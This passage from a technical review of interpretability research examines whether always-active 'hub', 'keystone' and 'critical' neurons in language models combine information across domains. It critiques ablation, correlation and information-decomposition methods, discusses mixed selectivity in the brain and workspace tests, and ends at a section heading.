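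## Neurons that are active in every domain

Attribution on minimal pairs misses any neuron with the same activation on both prompts, and Armstrong and colleagues set aside the most active 0.1% of neurons before they looked for specialists. Other researchers have searched for these units and found small sets that are highly active or highly connected on every text they tried. Switching off such a set often leaves a model unable to answer any question. These units are obvious candidates for hubs that combine information from many domains, but they may instead be active everywhere because every computation needs them for some routine purpose, such as keeping activations at a usable scale.

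### Hubs in a correlation graph

To build their correlation graphs, Zheng and colleagues run a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and link each pair of units in a layer, i and j, by the Pearson correlation of their values:

r(i, j) = Σ (h_i − mean_i)(h_j − mean_j) / √(Σ (h_i − mean_i)² × Σ (h_j − mean_j)²)

where the sums run over the tokens. A layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B has 896 units, which gives about 401,000 pairs. The researchers averaged these graphs over many texts, took the 50 units with the highest degree, and checked how often each was also a hub on individual texts. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs on every text.

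The subject of the text made little difference to the graph as a whole. Zheng and colleagues built an average graph for each of ten academic subjects, and every pair of these graphs had a correlation above 0.9. The graphs for mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with each other and below 0.95 with the graph for law.

They then tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU with 1% of the units in each model's middle layer set to zero at every token. Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the units with the highest degree lowered accuracy the most.

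| Model | Drop in accuracy after removing hubs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.8% |

It is unclear whether these drops are percentage points or percentages of the original score. In a separate pruning experiment, the 1.5B model still scored just over 51% after a drop of 11.73%. If drops are relative, the intact model scored about 58%, and removing the hubs left it at about 25%, which is what guessing gives on a test with four options. If drops are in points, removing the hubs left it at about 5%. The relative reading seems more likely, and all five models may have been reduced to guessing. That would also explain why the drop grows with model size, since a fall to 25% is a 45% loss for a model that starts at 46% and a 70% loss for one that starts at 83%.

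The comparison with the most active units is the more useful control. It suggests that degree captures something that average activation does not, although the two sets may overlap. But neither control rules out an effect from extreme values at a single token. In many transformers, a few numbers in the vector become very large at a fixed position such as the first token, and the correlation formula includes that token. Suppose two units vary independently over 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 1, but both jump to 100 at the first token. Their correlation would be about 0.95. Every text has a first token, so the same units would look like hubs every time. Recalculating the degrees without the first token would test this.

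Zheng and colleagues also found a unit that seems to affect some subjects more than others. Fixing this unit, in layer 12 of the 0.5B model, at various values changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in social science. However, they found it by trying units one at a time, and a search through hundreds of units will turn up some that look selective by chance.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of units whose activity rises and falls together. They used independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging that splits recorded activity into patterns that are as statistically independent as possible. They derived ten template patterns from a pooled sample, then counted matches in new texts. Two patterns match if their Jaccard overlap exceeds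 0.2, a cut-off they justify partly by how similar such patterns look to the eye. In Qwen2.5 3B, one template had 64 matches in news, 73 in encyclopaedia articles, 55 in mathematics and 58 in code, while another had 64 in code and none elsewhere. In ChatGLM3 6B, no template had more than eight matches in any kind of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely.

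### Correlation and direct connection

Two units can be highly correlated without either influencing the other, because both may receive the same signal from an earlier component. If each adds independent noise with a quarter of the signal's variance, their correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. When the signal marks punctuation, every unit that receives it will have a high degree in every domain.

In the graphs of Zheng and colleagues, the units are all entries in one vector at one layer. The model computes them in parallel, so no information passes between them within that layer. A hub in such a graph is a unit whose activity resembles that of many others, and the graph does not show where information comes from or goes.

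The degree of a unit also depends on the coordinates used for the vector. Suppose two entries are always equal, so the vector is (a, a). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into (1.41a, 0), and the correlation disappears because the second entry no longer varies. With suitable changes to its weights, a model can use the rotated vector and give the same outputs. The ablation results suggest that the original coordinates do matter in practice, but they don't show that correlated units pass information to each other.

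A search for highly correlated units could also miss a unit that integrates two domains. Suppose A and B are independent signals, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third unit computes A × B. Its value depends entirely on the combination of A and B, yet it has zero correlation with either one. A unit that integrates two domains in this way could therefore have a very low degree.

### Keystone neurons

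Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, select neurons by activation instead. They use the same broad definition of a neuron as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (any row or column of a weight matrix), which gives 1,245,184 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They give the model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a mathematics problem in another language. For each prompt, they average the absolute activation of every neuron over the tokens of the response and keep the top fraction within each matrix. The neurons kept for all four prompts become candidates. They then set a growing fraction of the candidates to zero until the model fails, and call the resulting set keystone neurons.

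The sets were tiny in most of the 19 models. Llama 3.1 8B had 30 keystone neurons and its instruction-tuned version had 90. Removing a model's keystone neurons reduced its accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks in all 19 models. The collapse is expected because failure helps to determine the size of the set, but the small number of neurons needed is surprising. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers had to remove 144,064 random neurons before all four scores reached zero.

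The effect on next-token prediction varied much more. The table gives perplexity on C4, a collection of web text.

| Model | Neurons removed | Intact | Without keystone neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 126 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90 | 11.8 | 522 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1,077 | 12.4 | 18,824 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct | 11,483 | 14.8 | 207 | 14.5 |

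Qwen3 8B still predicted web text fairly well, with its error rising by only 0.22 nats, but it scored zero on every benchmark. A score below guessing suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers, as with BLOOMZ on XNLI. One possible reason is that a perplexity test supplies the correct text at every step, while on the benchmarks the model has to continue from its own output, so small errors can build up.

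In control experiments by Ji and colleagues, removing neurons with unusually large weights did less damage, though in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct it still cut accuracy on mathematics from 74.8% to 10.8%. Replacing each keystone neuron with a random one from the same matrix caused complete collapse, as did fixing the keystone neurons at their average activation over a response. The last result rules out the simplest general function for these neurons, which is supplying a constant that later layers depend on. It is somewhat puzzling, because the neurons vary little relative to their average. But a small relative variation may be large compared with other signals. If a neuron's average is 100, for example, a variation of 5% is 5 units. The model evidently needs the right value at each token, but that value could depend on the scale of the computation as easily as on its subject.

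The sets of neurons were stable when the researchers changed the prompts. Across five groups of prompts, the average overlap was between 74% and 97%, depending on the model. However, the prompts covered the domains thinly. All five multilingual prompts were arithmetic problems in Chinese, so half the prompts in each group were about mathematics.

Ji and colleagues conclude that keystone neurons form mostly during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, because the overlap in these neurons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions was high in most families, though much lower in Gemma 3. They did not track the neurons during pretraining, so the result doesn't show when they appear. Later training can also add many keystone neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 30 before instruction tuning and 90 after, so at least 60 of the 90 are new.

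Fine-tuning only the 42 keystone neurons of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mathematics raised its GSM8K score from 29.3% to 50.3%, while fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 45.0%. Fine-tuning the keystone neurons also raised the programming score from 24.6% to 33.9%, although the training data contained only mathematics problems. The training may therefore have changed something general, such as how the model sets out an answer. The researchers did not report fine-tuning an equal number of random neurons, so the gains may not be specific to the keystone neurons.

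### Critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token text 100 times and measure each unit's sensitivity as the average change in its activation. They then set units to zero one by one, starting with the most sensitive, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold. In 21 models this took between 3 and 45 units, most of them in the output projections of MLP blocks in the first and last layers.

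The abstract reports that perplexity rises by up to 20 orders of magnitude in a 72-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results show that rise in Gemma 7B, where perplexity went from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. In Qwen2.5 72B, it went from 10 to about 22,000, a little over three orders of magnitude. Qin and colleagues also define "neuron" unusually broadly. They count over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, while the 32B version has only 1.77 million MLP neurons in the strict sense.

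The method selected the same units for texts in English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish, as long as the text had more than about ten tokens, and further training did not change their locations. When the researchers removed the units, perplexity stayed close to normal for the first few, then rose sharply once enough were gone. They interpret this as a tightly linked circuit in which the remaining units can compensate for the first losses. Redundant units that all keep the vector at the right scale would behave the same way.

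Three models with about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks after the ablation, partly because of how the benchmarks were scored. On the knowledge test, only a reply in the form "The answer is (X)" counted, and the programming test measured whether the model produced code at all. Two of the damaged models wrote endless backslashes, and the third produced a jumble of characters.

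All three studies used Qwen2.5 7B, in its base or instruction-tuned version, but the sets of units they removed differ greatly in size. Zheng and colleagues removed 1% of one layer, or about 36 units. Ji and colleagues removed 966 from the base model and 1,077 from the tuned one, and Qin and colleagues removed 10. Comparing the sets in a single model would show whether the smaller ones lie within the largest.

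### Massive activations and super weights

Two findings from 2024 suggest what some of these neurons may be doing. According to Qin and colleagues, Sun and colleagues discovered that a few activations, now called massive activations, are extremely large at fixed positions across many layers. Yu and colleagues found super weights, single parameters in the output projection of an MLP block whose removal can cripple a model. Each super weight connects one MLP neuron to one number in the residual stream, so a large activation multiplied by a large weight can make that number extreme. The critical neurons are also mostly in MLP output projections.

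Later work connects massive activations to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. An attention head must divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can see, even if none of them is relevant, and in that case the weight often goes to the first token.

According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalisation connects extreme activations to attention sinks. Before each block, the model divides the vector by its root mean square. If a vector has 4,096 numbers, one of them 1,000 and the rest around 1, its root mean square is about 15.7, so after division the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.06. This removes almost everything that distinguished the token from others. The result is nearly constant, and the model can use it like a fixed parameter to direct the spare weight of attention heads. *A Single Layer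 to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that the extreme values appear abruptly in one layer, then keep a stable direction and constrain attention in later layers.

Some of the evidence comes from changing the architecture, which is more informative than deleting a unit. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a study that gave attention heads a learnable bias, after which the sink moved from the first token to the bias. In another study, adding an explicit scaling factor to attention prevented both the outliers and the sinks. The extreme values therefore probably served to scale attention, since they did not form when the model had another way to do it. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that a change in normalisation can suppress massive activations without removing the sinks, so the two do not always occur together.

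This is fairly strong evidence against treating massive activations as cross-domain hubs. Later layers cannot use a value that hardly changes with the text to determine whether a question concerns medicine, law or both.

### Routine text in GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examines the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and describes seven "consensus" neurons, each of which fires on more than 75% of tokens. They would count as generalists by most activation counts. Their output directions and the kinds of token they respond to most suggest that they track ordinary features of language. One, for example, fires especially on dates, currencies and names.

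The number of consensus neurons that fire predicts whether the layer helps. When none fired, the layer raised the probability of the correct next token by an average of 0.187. When all seven fired, which happened on 38% of tokens, it lowered that probability by 0.020. The layer went from helping to harming between four and five active neurons. Agreement among the neurons therefore seems to indicate routine text, where earlier layers have already predicted the next token well. Balogh calls this signal diagnostic rather than causal, because no single neuron controls what the layer does.

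Another group in the same layer shows that neurons can have large activations but little effect on perplexity. On the 11.3% of tokens that the layer treats as exceptions, five neurons supply 54% of the size of the combined output of the layer's 20 exception neurons and the remaining neurons. These five push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". Setting all five to zero raised perplexity by only 0.2%.

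Balogh also applied an attribution method that earlier researchers had used to find neurons that store facts. Eight neurons ranked near the top for 16 to 19 of 20 factual prompts, whose answers included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", the symbol for gold. By this measure, the neurons span geography, astronomy and chemistry. But when he removed the 20 top-ranked neurons for each prompt, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points, because the neurons had been pushing predictions towards common words and away from the fact. They affect predictions in many subjects without combining information from them, though this evidence comes from one layer of a small model, and he found no comparable structure in the earlier layers.

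### Combination or general service

The possible functions of an always-active unit lead to different predictions.

| Possible function | What its activation should follow | What should suffer first if it is weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Combining domains | A particular pairing, such as a drug and a statute | Questions that need both domains |
| Scaling | The size of the vector or the position of the token | All text, whatever its subject |
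| Attention sink | The first token or another fixed position | The distribution of attention over tokens |
| Output confidence | How predictable the next token is | How sharply the model favours its top candidates |
| Routine syntax | Punctuation, articles and clause boundaries | Fluency in every subject |

Massive activations fit the second and third rows, and the consensus neurons in GPT-2 fit the last two. The functions of the correlation hubs, keystone neurons and critical neurons are less certain. The main evidence for their importance is that the model collapses without them, which doesn't show which rows they fit.

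Suppose a model scores 80% on medicine, 80% on law and 60% on questions that need both. Removing a neuron that only connects the two subjects might lower the combined score to 25% and leave the other two unchanged. Removing a neuron that keeps every vector at a usable scale would lower all three scores to 0%, because every answer depends on it. Removing a neuron that did both jobs would also lower all three to 0%, because the combined score can't fall any further once the model writes only backslashes.

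Total collapse is therefore consistent with integration but isn't evidence for it. A control with random neurons doesn't help, since it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than others. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help either, because a model that can't write will fail all of them.

Weakening the units slightly would be more informative, since the model could still answer and some abilities might decline before others. Ji and colleagues did something close to this by multiplying the outputs of keystone neurons by a range of factors in two Qwen2.5 models. Performance fell steeply as the factor moved away from 1 in either direction, much faster than when random neurons were scaled. But they combined the four benchmarks into a single score, so the result cannot show whether mathematics problems in other languages, which draw on two domains at once, failed before the rest.

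## Tests of whether a unit combines information

To count as integrating, a unit must produce output that depends on the combination of two domains, and the model must use that output in a task that requires both. Each condition needs its own test.

### The factorial test

Researchers can check the first condition with four kinds of text, containing neither input, only the first (A), only the second (B), or both. To test for medicines and legal rules, they could write about a shop that sells either umbrellas or codeine, and that either closes at six or needs a licence. They have to measure the neuron's activation at a token after both phrases, because attention heads cannot bring the two together any earlier.

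If the neuron simply adds its responses, its activation on the text with both inputs should be A + B − neither. The interaction is the difference between the actual activation and this prediction:

interaction = both − A − B + neither

| Neuron | Neither | Medicine alone | Law alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
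| Either | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −6 |

Most activation measures would count the additive neuron as a generalist, but medicine changes its activation by the same amount whether or not the text mentions law. The conjunction neuron behaves like the prescription neuron. The third neuron responds equally to either input or to both, as a neuron for "dwelling" might respond to "house" and "casa". Its interaction is not zero even though the inputs are redundant, so researchers need to look at all four activations as well as the interaction value.

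The result also depends on the scale used to measure activation. Activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give an interaction of 2, but their logarithms give an interaction of zero, because 6 is 2 × 3. Raw activation is the sensible scale for an MLP neuron, since the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to it.

Activations vary with wording, so a test needs many sets of four texts and a check of whether the average interaction differs from zero. Neuroscientists do this with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which separates the effects of several factors. They call a significant interaction nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the example of a "grandmother" cell, which responds to one combination of features but to none of those features individually.

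Armstrong et al. and Han et al. used material from one domain at a time, so no analysis of their data could reveal an interaction between domains.

### Interactions between unrelated features

A neuron can show an interaction between two unrelated topics. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights of 2 on both knitting and tax law, and a bias of −1. Before the ReLU, its total is −1 for a text with neither topic, 1 for a text with only one of them, and 3 for a text with both, so the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = 0. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, and the interaction becomes 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. This interaction comes from the shape of the ReLU, and the neuron may respond to both topics only because of superposition.

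Gated neurons produce interactions even more readily because they multiply two signals. If each topic adds 1 to both the gate and the other signal, the activation is 0 with neither topic, 0.73 with either topic alone and 3.52 with both, an interaction of 2.06. Normalisation also produces interactions, because adding a second topic can shrink the signal for the first.

Such interactions can be common in simulated networks. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* examines a reservoir, a network whose internal connections stay fixed while its output connections are trained. In 30 simulations with 1,000 neurons each, 99.9% of the neurons had a significant interaction between two task variables. If nearly every neuron in a network passes the test, we can infer little about a particular neuron's function from its result.

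Researchers therefore need a causal test for the second condition. One option is to remove the interaction and keep the rest of the neuron's response. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 with neither input, 2 or 3 with only one of them, and 9 with both. On texts with both inputs, researchers could replace the 9 with 5, the additive prediction. They would then ask the model some questions about those texts that need both the medicine and the rule, such as whether the shop may sell codeine, and others that need only one, such as what codeine treats. If accuracy fell only on the questions that need both, that would be good evidence that the model uses the combination. A null result would be harder to interpret, because other neurons might carry the same combination.

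### Mixed selectivity in the brain

This reasoning comes from research on the prefrontal cortex, where many cells respond to hard-to-describe mixtures of variables. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. They could decode each aspect of the task from the population of cells even after removing individual cells' selectivity for that aspect. They argue that nonlinear mixtures let later neurons compute many more functions than specialised responses would.

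The exclusive-or function shows why. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a later neuron takes a weighted sum of additive neurons. Every additive neuron has an interaction of zero, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the weights. The exclusive-or has an interaction of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and a threshold on the weighted sum cannot produce it either. With one more neuron that fires only when both inputs are present, the solution is easy:

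output = A − 2 × (A and B) + B

A task that requires both inputs to be present can be solved without a neuron that combines them. If two neurons each respond to a different input, their sum across the four possible cases is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 1.5 identifies the case where both inputs are present. A language model that chooses its most likely next token applies a kind of threshold, so it could answer some questions that need both domains without any neuron that combines them. Questions with an exclusive-or structure are therefore a better test. For example, a rule might forbid the sale of only prescription medicines in one country and only non-prescription medicines in another.

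Rigotti and colleagues also connected mixed selectivity to behaviour. They found that the dimensionality of the neural activity, roughly the number of independent patterns in it, collapsed when the monkeys made errors. This evidence is limited because, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the recorded population reached its maximum dimensionality only after the researchers enlarged it by resampling. A simulated population of specialised cells with matching noise stayed below the maximum.

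*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a study of mice in which the correct turn depended on the exclusive-or of two visual cues. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86% less information about this combination when the mice chose wrongly. The comparison used trials with identical cues, so differences in what the mice saw cannot explain the drop. But the result is still a correlation, since inattention could have caused both the drop and the errors.

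Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in either area. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* finds that most cells that responded to both location and reward combined the two additively. These cells are generalists for the two variables but would fail the factorial test.

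It is also unclear why mixing arises. Fixed random connections can produce it, but Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues found in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (2014) that simple models with such connections only partly explained data from monkeys. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman suggest in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) that mixing helps unreliable cells transmit information reliably. A neuron might therefore mix two features to protect both from noise, even if no task requires combining them.

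### Synergy and redundancy

Information theory offers another way to describe combination. Mutual information, written I(A; Y), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Riedl and Rosas present it as a common test for claims that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. The parts must satisfy three equations:

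I(A; Y) = redundancy + unique information in A

I(B; Y) = redundancy + unique information in B

I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + both unique parts + synergy

Suppose A and B are independent fair coin flips and Y is their exclusive-or. Knowing either one alone leaves Y at 50–50, so it gives zero bits about Y. Knowing both determines Y and gives one bit. If none of the parts of this information can be negative, redundancy and unique information must be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

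Most cases are harder because there are four unknowns and only three equations. Researchers have to define one part separately, and they often choose redundancy. The simplest rule sets redundancy to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y). *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a definition of unique information that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. The two approaches can give different answers about whether a neuron combines information. The table shows the results of both for three of the imaginary neurons. The sources are the presence of medicine and the presence of law, the target is the activation, and the four texts are equally common.

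| Neuron | Information from one source (bits) | Information from both | Synergy by the minimum rule | Synergy by Bertschinger's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunction | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Additive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The additive neuron has a different activation on each text, so medicine and law each account for one bit. The minimum rule treats these equal amounts as the same information, even though they concern different facts. It counts one bit as redundancy, nothing as unique and the remaining bit as synergy, which is twice the synergy it gives the conjunction neuron. Bertschinger's definition counts both bits as unique and neither as synergy.

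Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the minimum rule suits normally distributed variables but may be inappropriate for others, for which it gives an upper bound on redundancy. In the equations, each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy, so the rule then gives an upper bound on synergy too. They respond that many definitions of redundancy agree in practical cases, but that no definition is best for every purpose because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible.

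Researchers can apply the method to single neurons. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) treats each neuron in a small memory network as a channel and decomposes the information in its output. Riedl and Rosas also cite work on other neural networks in which synergy increased as the networks learned more varied tasks, and tasks that required combining inputs depended on synergistic neurons. However, the main study of language models used units larger than single neurons.

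### A synergistic core of heads and experts

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues looked for synergy between attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and between experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They wrote 60 prompts in six categories, ranging from grammar correction to comforting a friend, and had each model generate 100 tokens per prompt. At every token they recorded the length of each head's or expert's output vector.

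Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then analysed the units in pairs with integrated information decomposition, which extends the method to changes over time. The sources are the two units' values at one token, and the target is both units' values at the next. At each token, information can be redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. They measured synergy by the term for information that is synergistic at both tokens, and redundancy by the term for information that is redundant at both. For each unit, they averaged both measures over all its pairs, ranked the units on each, and subtracted one rank from the other.

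In every model, units in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and units in the early and late layers ranked as mostly redundant. The researchers call the middle group a synergistic core, after a similar pattern in the human brain. Strong synergistic links formed a network with short paths between units, while redundant links formed more separate modules.

A test of whether the architecture alone produces the pattern used saved versions of Pythia-1B from different stages of training. At the earliest steps, the ranks showed no pattern across layers, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually. This is good evidence that training creates the pattern, though it comes from one model.

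Next, they switched off units in order of rank, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model. The probabilities changed more than when they switched off units in random order, a control they ran five times. In another experiment, they added random noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads, the most redundant 25%, or a random subset. Scores on the MATH benchmark fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones.

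They also trained selected heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave higher MATH scores than training a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. A value of 5.0 means the runs hardly overlapped, but the gain could still be small. If the spread were 0.4 points, for example, the gain would be 2 points. With supervised training on worked solutions, scores did not differ significantly between the three versions.

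Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this contrast to the training method, arguing that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation while supervised training promotes memorisation. They did not test that explanation directly, and the two kinds of training used different data.

### Objections to the synergistic core

The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which may matter for reasons unrelated to synergy. The random heads come from every layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe a comparison with random heads from the same layers, which would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

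By contrast, some earlier studies found that models could lose middle layers without much damage. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that require little integration. Their mathematics result is consistent with this explanation, but they did not compare tasks that need integration with equally difficult tasks that don't.

A more basic concern is that the measure may find synergy between heads that never interact. Suppose two heads have outputs that are either high or low, independently of each other, and each keeps its value at the next token. Each head gives one bit about its own future and none about the other's, but solving for all 16 terms with the minimum rule gives two bits of persistent synergy and negative values for four other terms. Riedl and Rosas state that the study used this rule. The study's methods instead give an older rule, which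 compares the sources separately for each value of the target, but the result in this example is the same.

Heads with steady, independent outputs could therefore rank as highly synergistic. Researchers could check for this by pairing one head's outputs from one prompt with another head's outputs from a different prompt. Any synergy measured in these mismatched pairs could not come from the heads working together. If the middle-layer peak remained after they subtracted this baseline, the case for a synergistic core would be much stronger. The ablation results would be valid either way, but they might show only that heads with steady outputs are important.

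The ranks are also relative, so some heads will rank as the most synergistic in any model, even if all of them have very little synergy. Activity is recorded as the length of a head's output vector, which leaves out the vector's direction. A head could carry information about medicine at one token and law at the next, and its recorded activity would be the same if the two vectors had the same length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is a simplification and that they left out MLP layers.

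Riedl and Rosas defend the study's conclusions, but this is not independent support because Rosas is an author of both papers. They caution that the analysis covers only pairs of heads. With six or more sources, the full decomposition has too many terms to compute, so the analysis can't detect combinations that need three or more heads.

Even if the measure works as intended, it does not show that any unit integrates two named domains. None of the six categories was designed to test a combination of domains, and the researchers averaged the results over prompts. A test of integration would need medicine and law as the sources, as in the example with imaginary neurons, and a unit's activation as the target.

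### Relay and recombination in a workspace

Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, gives a more specific account of integration. It proposes that information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace, which broadcasts it to specialised processes. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. He and Wu (2026) write in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that Gurnee and colleagues found workspace-like representations in pretrained models and studied how these affect later processing.

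He and Wu argue that finding a workspace does not establish what a model computes with it. Suppose one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When the model is asked where the football is, the first module might send the holder's name to the second, which might then look up that person's location. He and Wu call this recombination. Alternatively, the first module might already have computed the location, and the second might only pass it on, which they call relay. In both cases the model answers correctly and fails when researchers cut the connection between the modules, so accuracy and ablation cannot distinguish recombination from relay.

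Their test uses two inputs. In the first, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers run the model on the first input but replace the message between the modules with the one from the second. Each possibility predicts a different answer:

| How the second module treats the message | Answer |
|---|---|
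| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays it | Kitchen |
| Combines it with its own memory | Hospital |

To check the test, He and Wu built small networks whose design fixed where the computation happened. The test correctly identified relay or recombination in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to a language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. Across four trained versions, replacing the message produced the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement.

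They also traced how the message had this effect. When they kept the new message but restored the second module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and inserted only the new queries, they reproduced the changed output in 2,047 cases. The message therefore worked by changing which fact the second module retrieved.

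Two other models with the same architecture differed only in their training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed when the workspace was ablated. Yet one gave the relayed answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the recombined answer in all 512. This is strong evidence that failure after ablation does not show that a unit combines information, at least in small models.

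Ablation can also miss units that a model uses. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules, so that either route could support an answer. When they set the workspace to zero, the models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512. Replacing the message still changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, compared with 3 and 2 when they added similar amounts of noise. Similarly, a neuron may contribute to a combination even if removing it does no harm, because other neurons can supply the same combination.

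The evidence from a pretrained transformer is more limited. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first generated a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Replacing the name's representation raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. He and Wu chose a place where they already knew the model had to look something up, so the result does not show that the model has a general workspace.

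Neither paper provides evidence about single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues studied representations, a term that usually refers to patterns or directions across many activations. He and Wu replaced whole messages and the representation of a name, each made up of many numbers. Their two kinds of fact, about possession and location, are also much more alike than medicine and law are.

Adapting the test by He and Wu to a neuron would require a further step. The prescription neuron has already combined medicine with law, so replacing its activation with the one from a second input should carry over the second input's answer. The test would classify that as relay, just as it would for a neuron that only forwards an answer from an earlier layer.

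To test whether a neuron combines two signals itself or forwards a combination from an earlier layer, researchers could intervene on its input. They would add the signal for a medicine, the signal for a legal rule, or both to the incoming vector, and calculate the interaction from the resulting activations. If the neuron combines the signals itself, it should respond only when both are present. If it forwards an earlier combination, adding either or both should have little effect, because the neuron depends on a different signal that already represents the combination. Researchers would need to know which directions in the vector represent medicine and law, and they would still need the causal test of whether the model uses the neuron's output.

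## How a neuron can appear to span domains without combining them

Researchers usually claim that a neuron spans several domains based on its activation, its attribution or the damage from ablating it. A neuron can pass all three tests without combining domains, because it carries unrelated features, because texts in different domains share words or a format, or because of how researchers chose the texts and neurons. These tests can also miss real combination, since a model may combine domains in a way that no single neuron reveals.

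### Two features in one neuron

Suppose neuron A's activation is 1 when a text mentions enzymes, 1 when it mentions tenancies, 2 when it mentions both and 0 otherwise. If one token in ten of the biology texts concerns enzymes and one in ten of the legal texts concerns tenancies, A's mean activation is 0.1 in biology, 0.1 in law, and 0 in history and arithmetic. With a threshold of 0.05, A counts as a generalist for two domains, although enzymes and tenancies are unrelated.

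The model can use A without confusing the topics if other neurons tell them apart. Suppose neuron B fires on enzymes, neuron C fires on tenancies, and a later layer calculates two signals:

enzyme signal = A + B − C

tenancy signal = A + C − B

| Text mentions | A | B | C | Enzyme signal | Tenancy signal | Enzyme signal without A | Tenancy signal without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
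| Tenancies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Setting A to zero halves the relevant signal in a text about one topic and removes both signals from a text about both. If the model needs a signal above 0.5 to recognise a topic, it can still answer questions about enzymes or tenancies alone, but it fails questions that need both. Researchers would expect the same pattern from a neuron that combines the two domains, but A only adds its responses, so its interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The interaction test therefore shows that A is not a hub, while ablation, even with questions that cross domains, would suggest that it is.

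This example has neurons to spare. In superposition they are scarce, so many neurons have to serve unrelated features in this way.

### Splitting a neuron into its meanings

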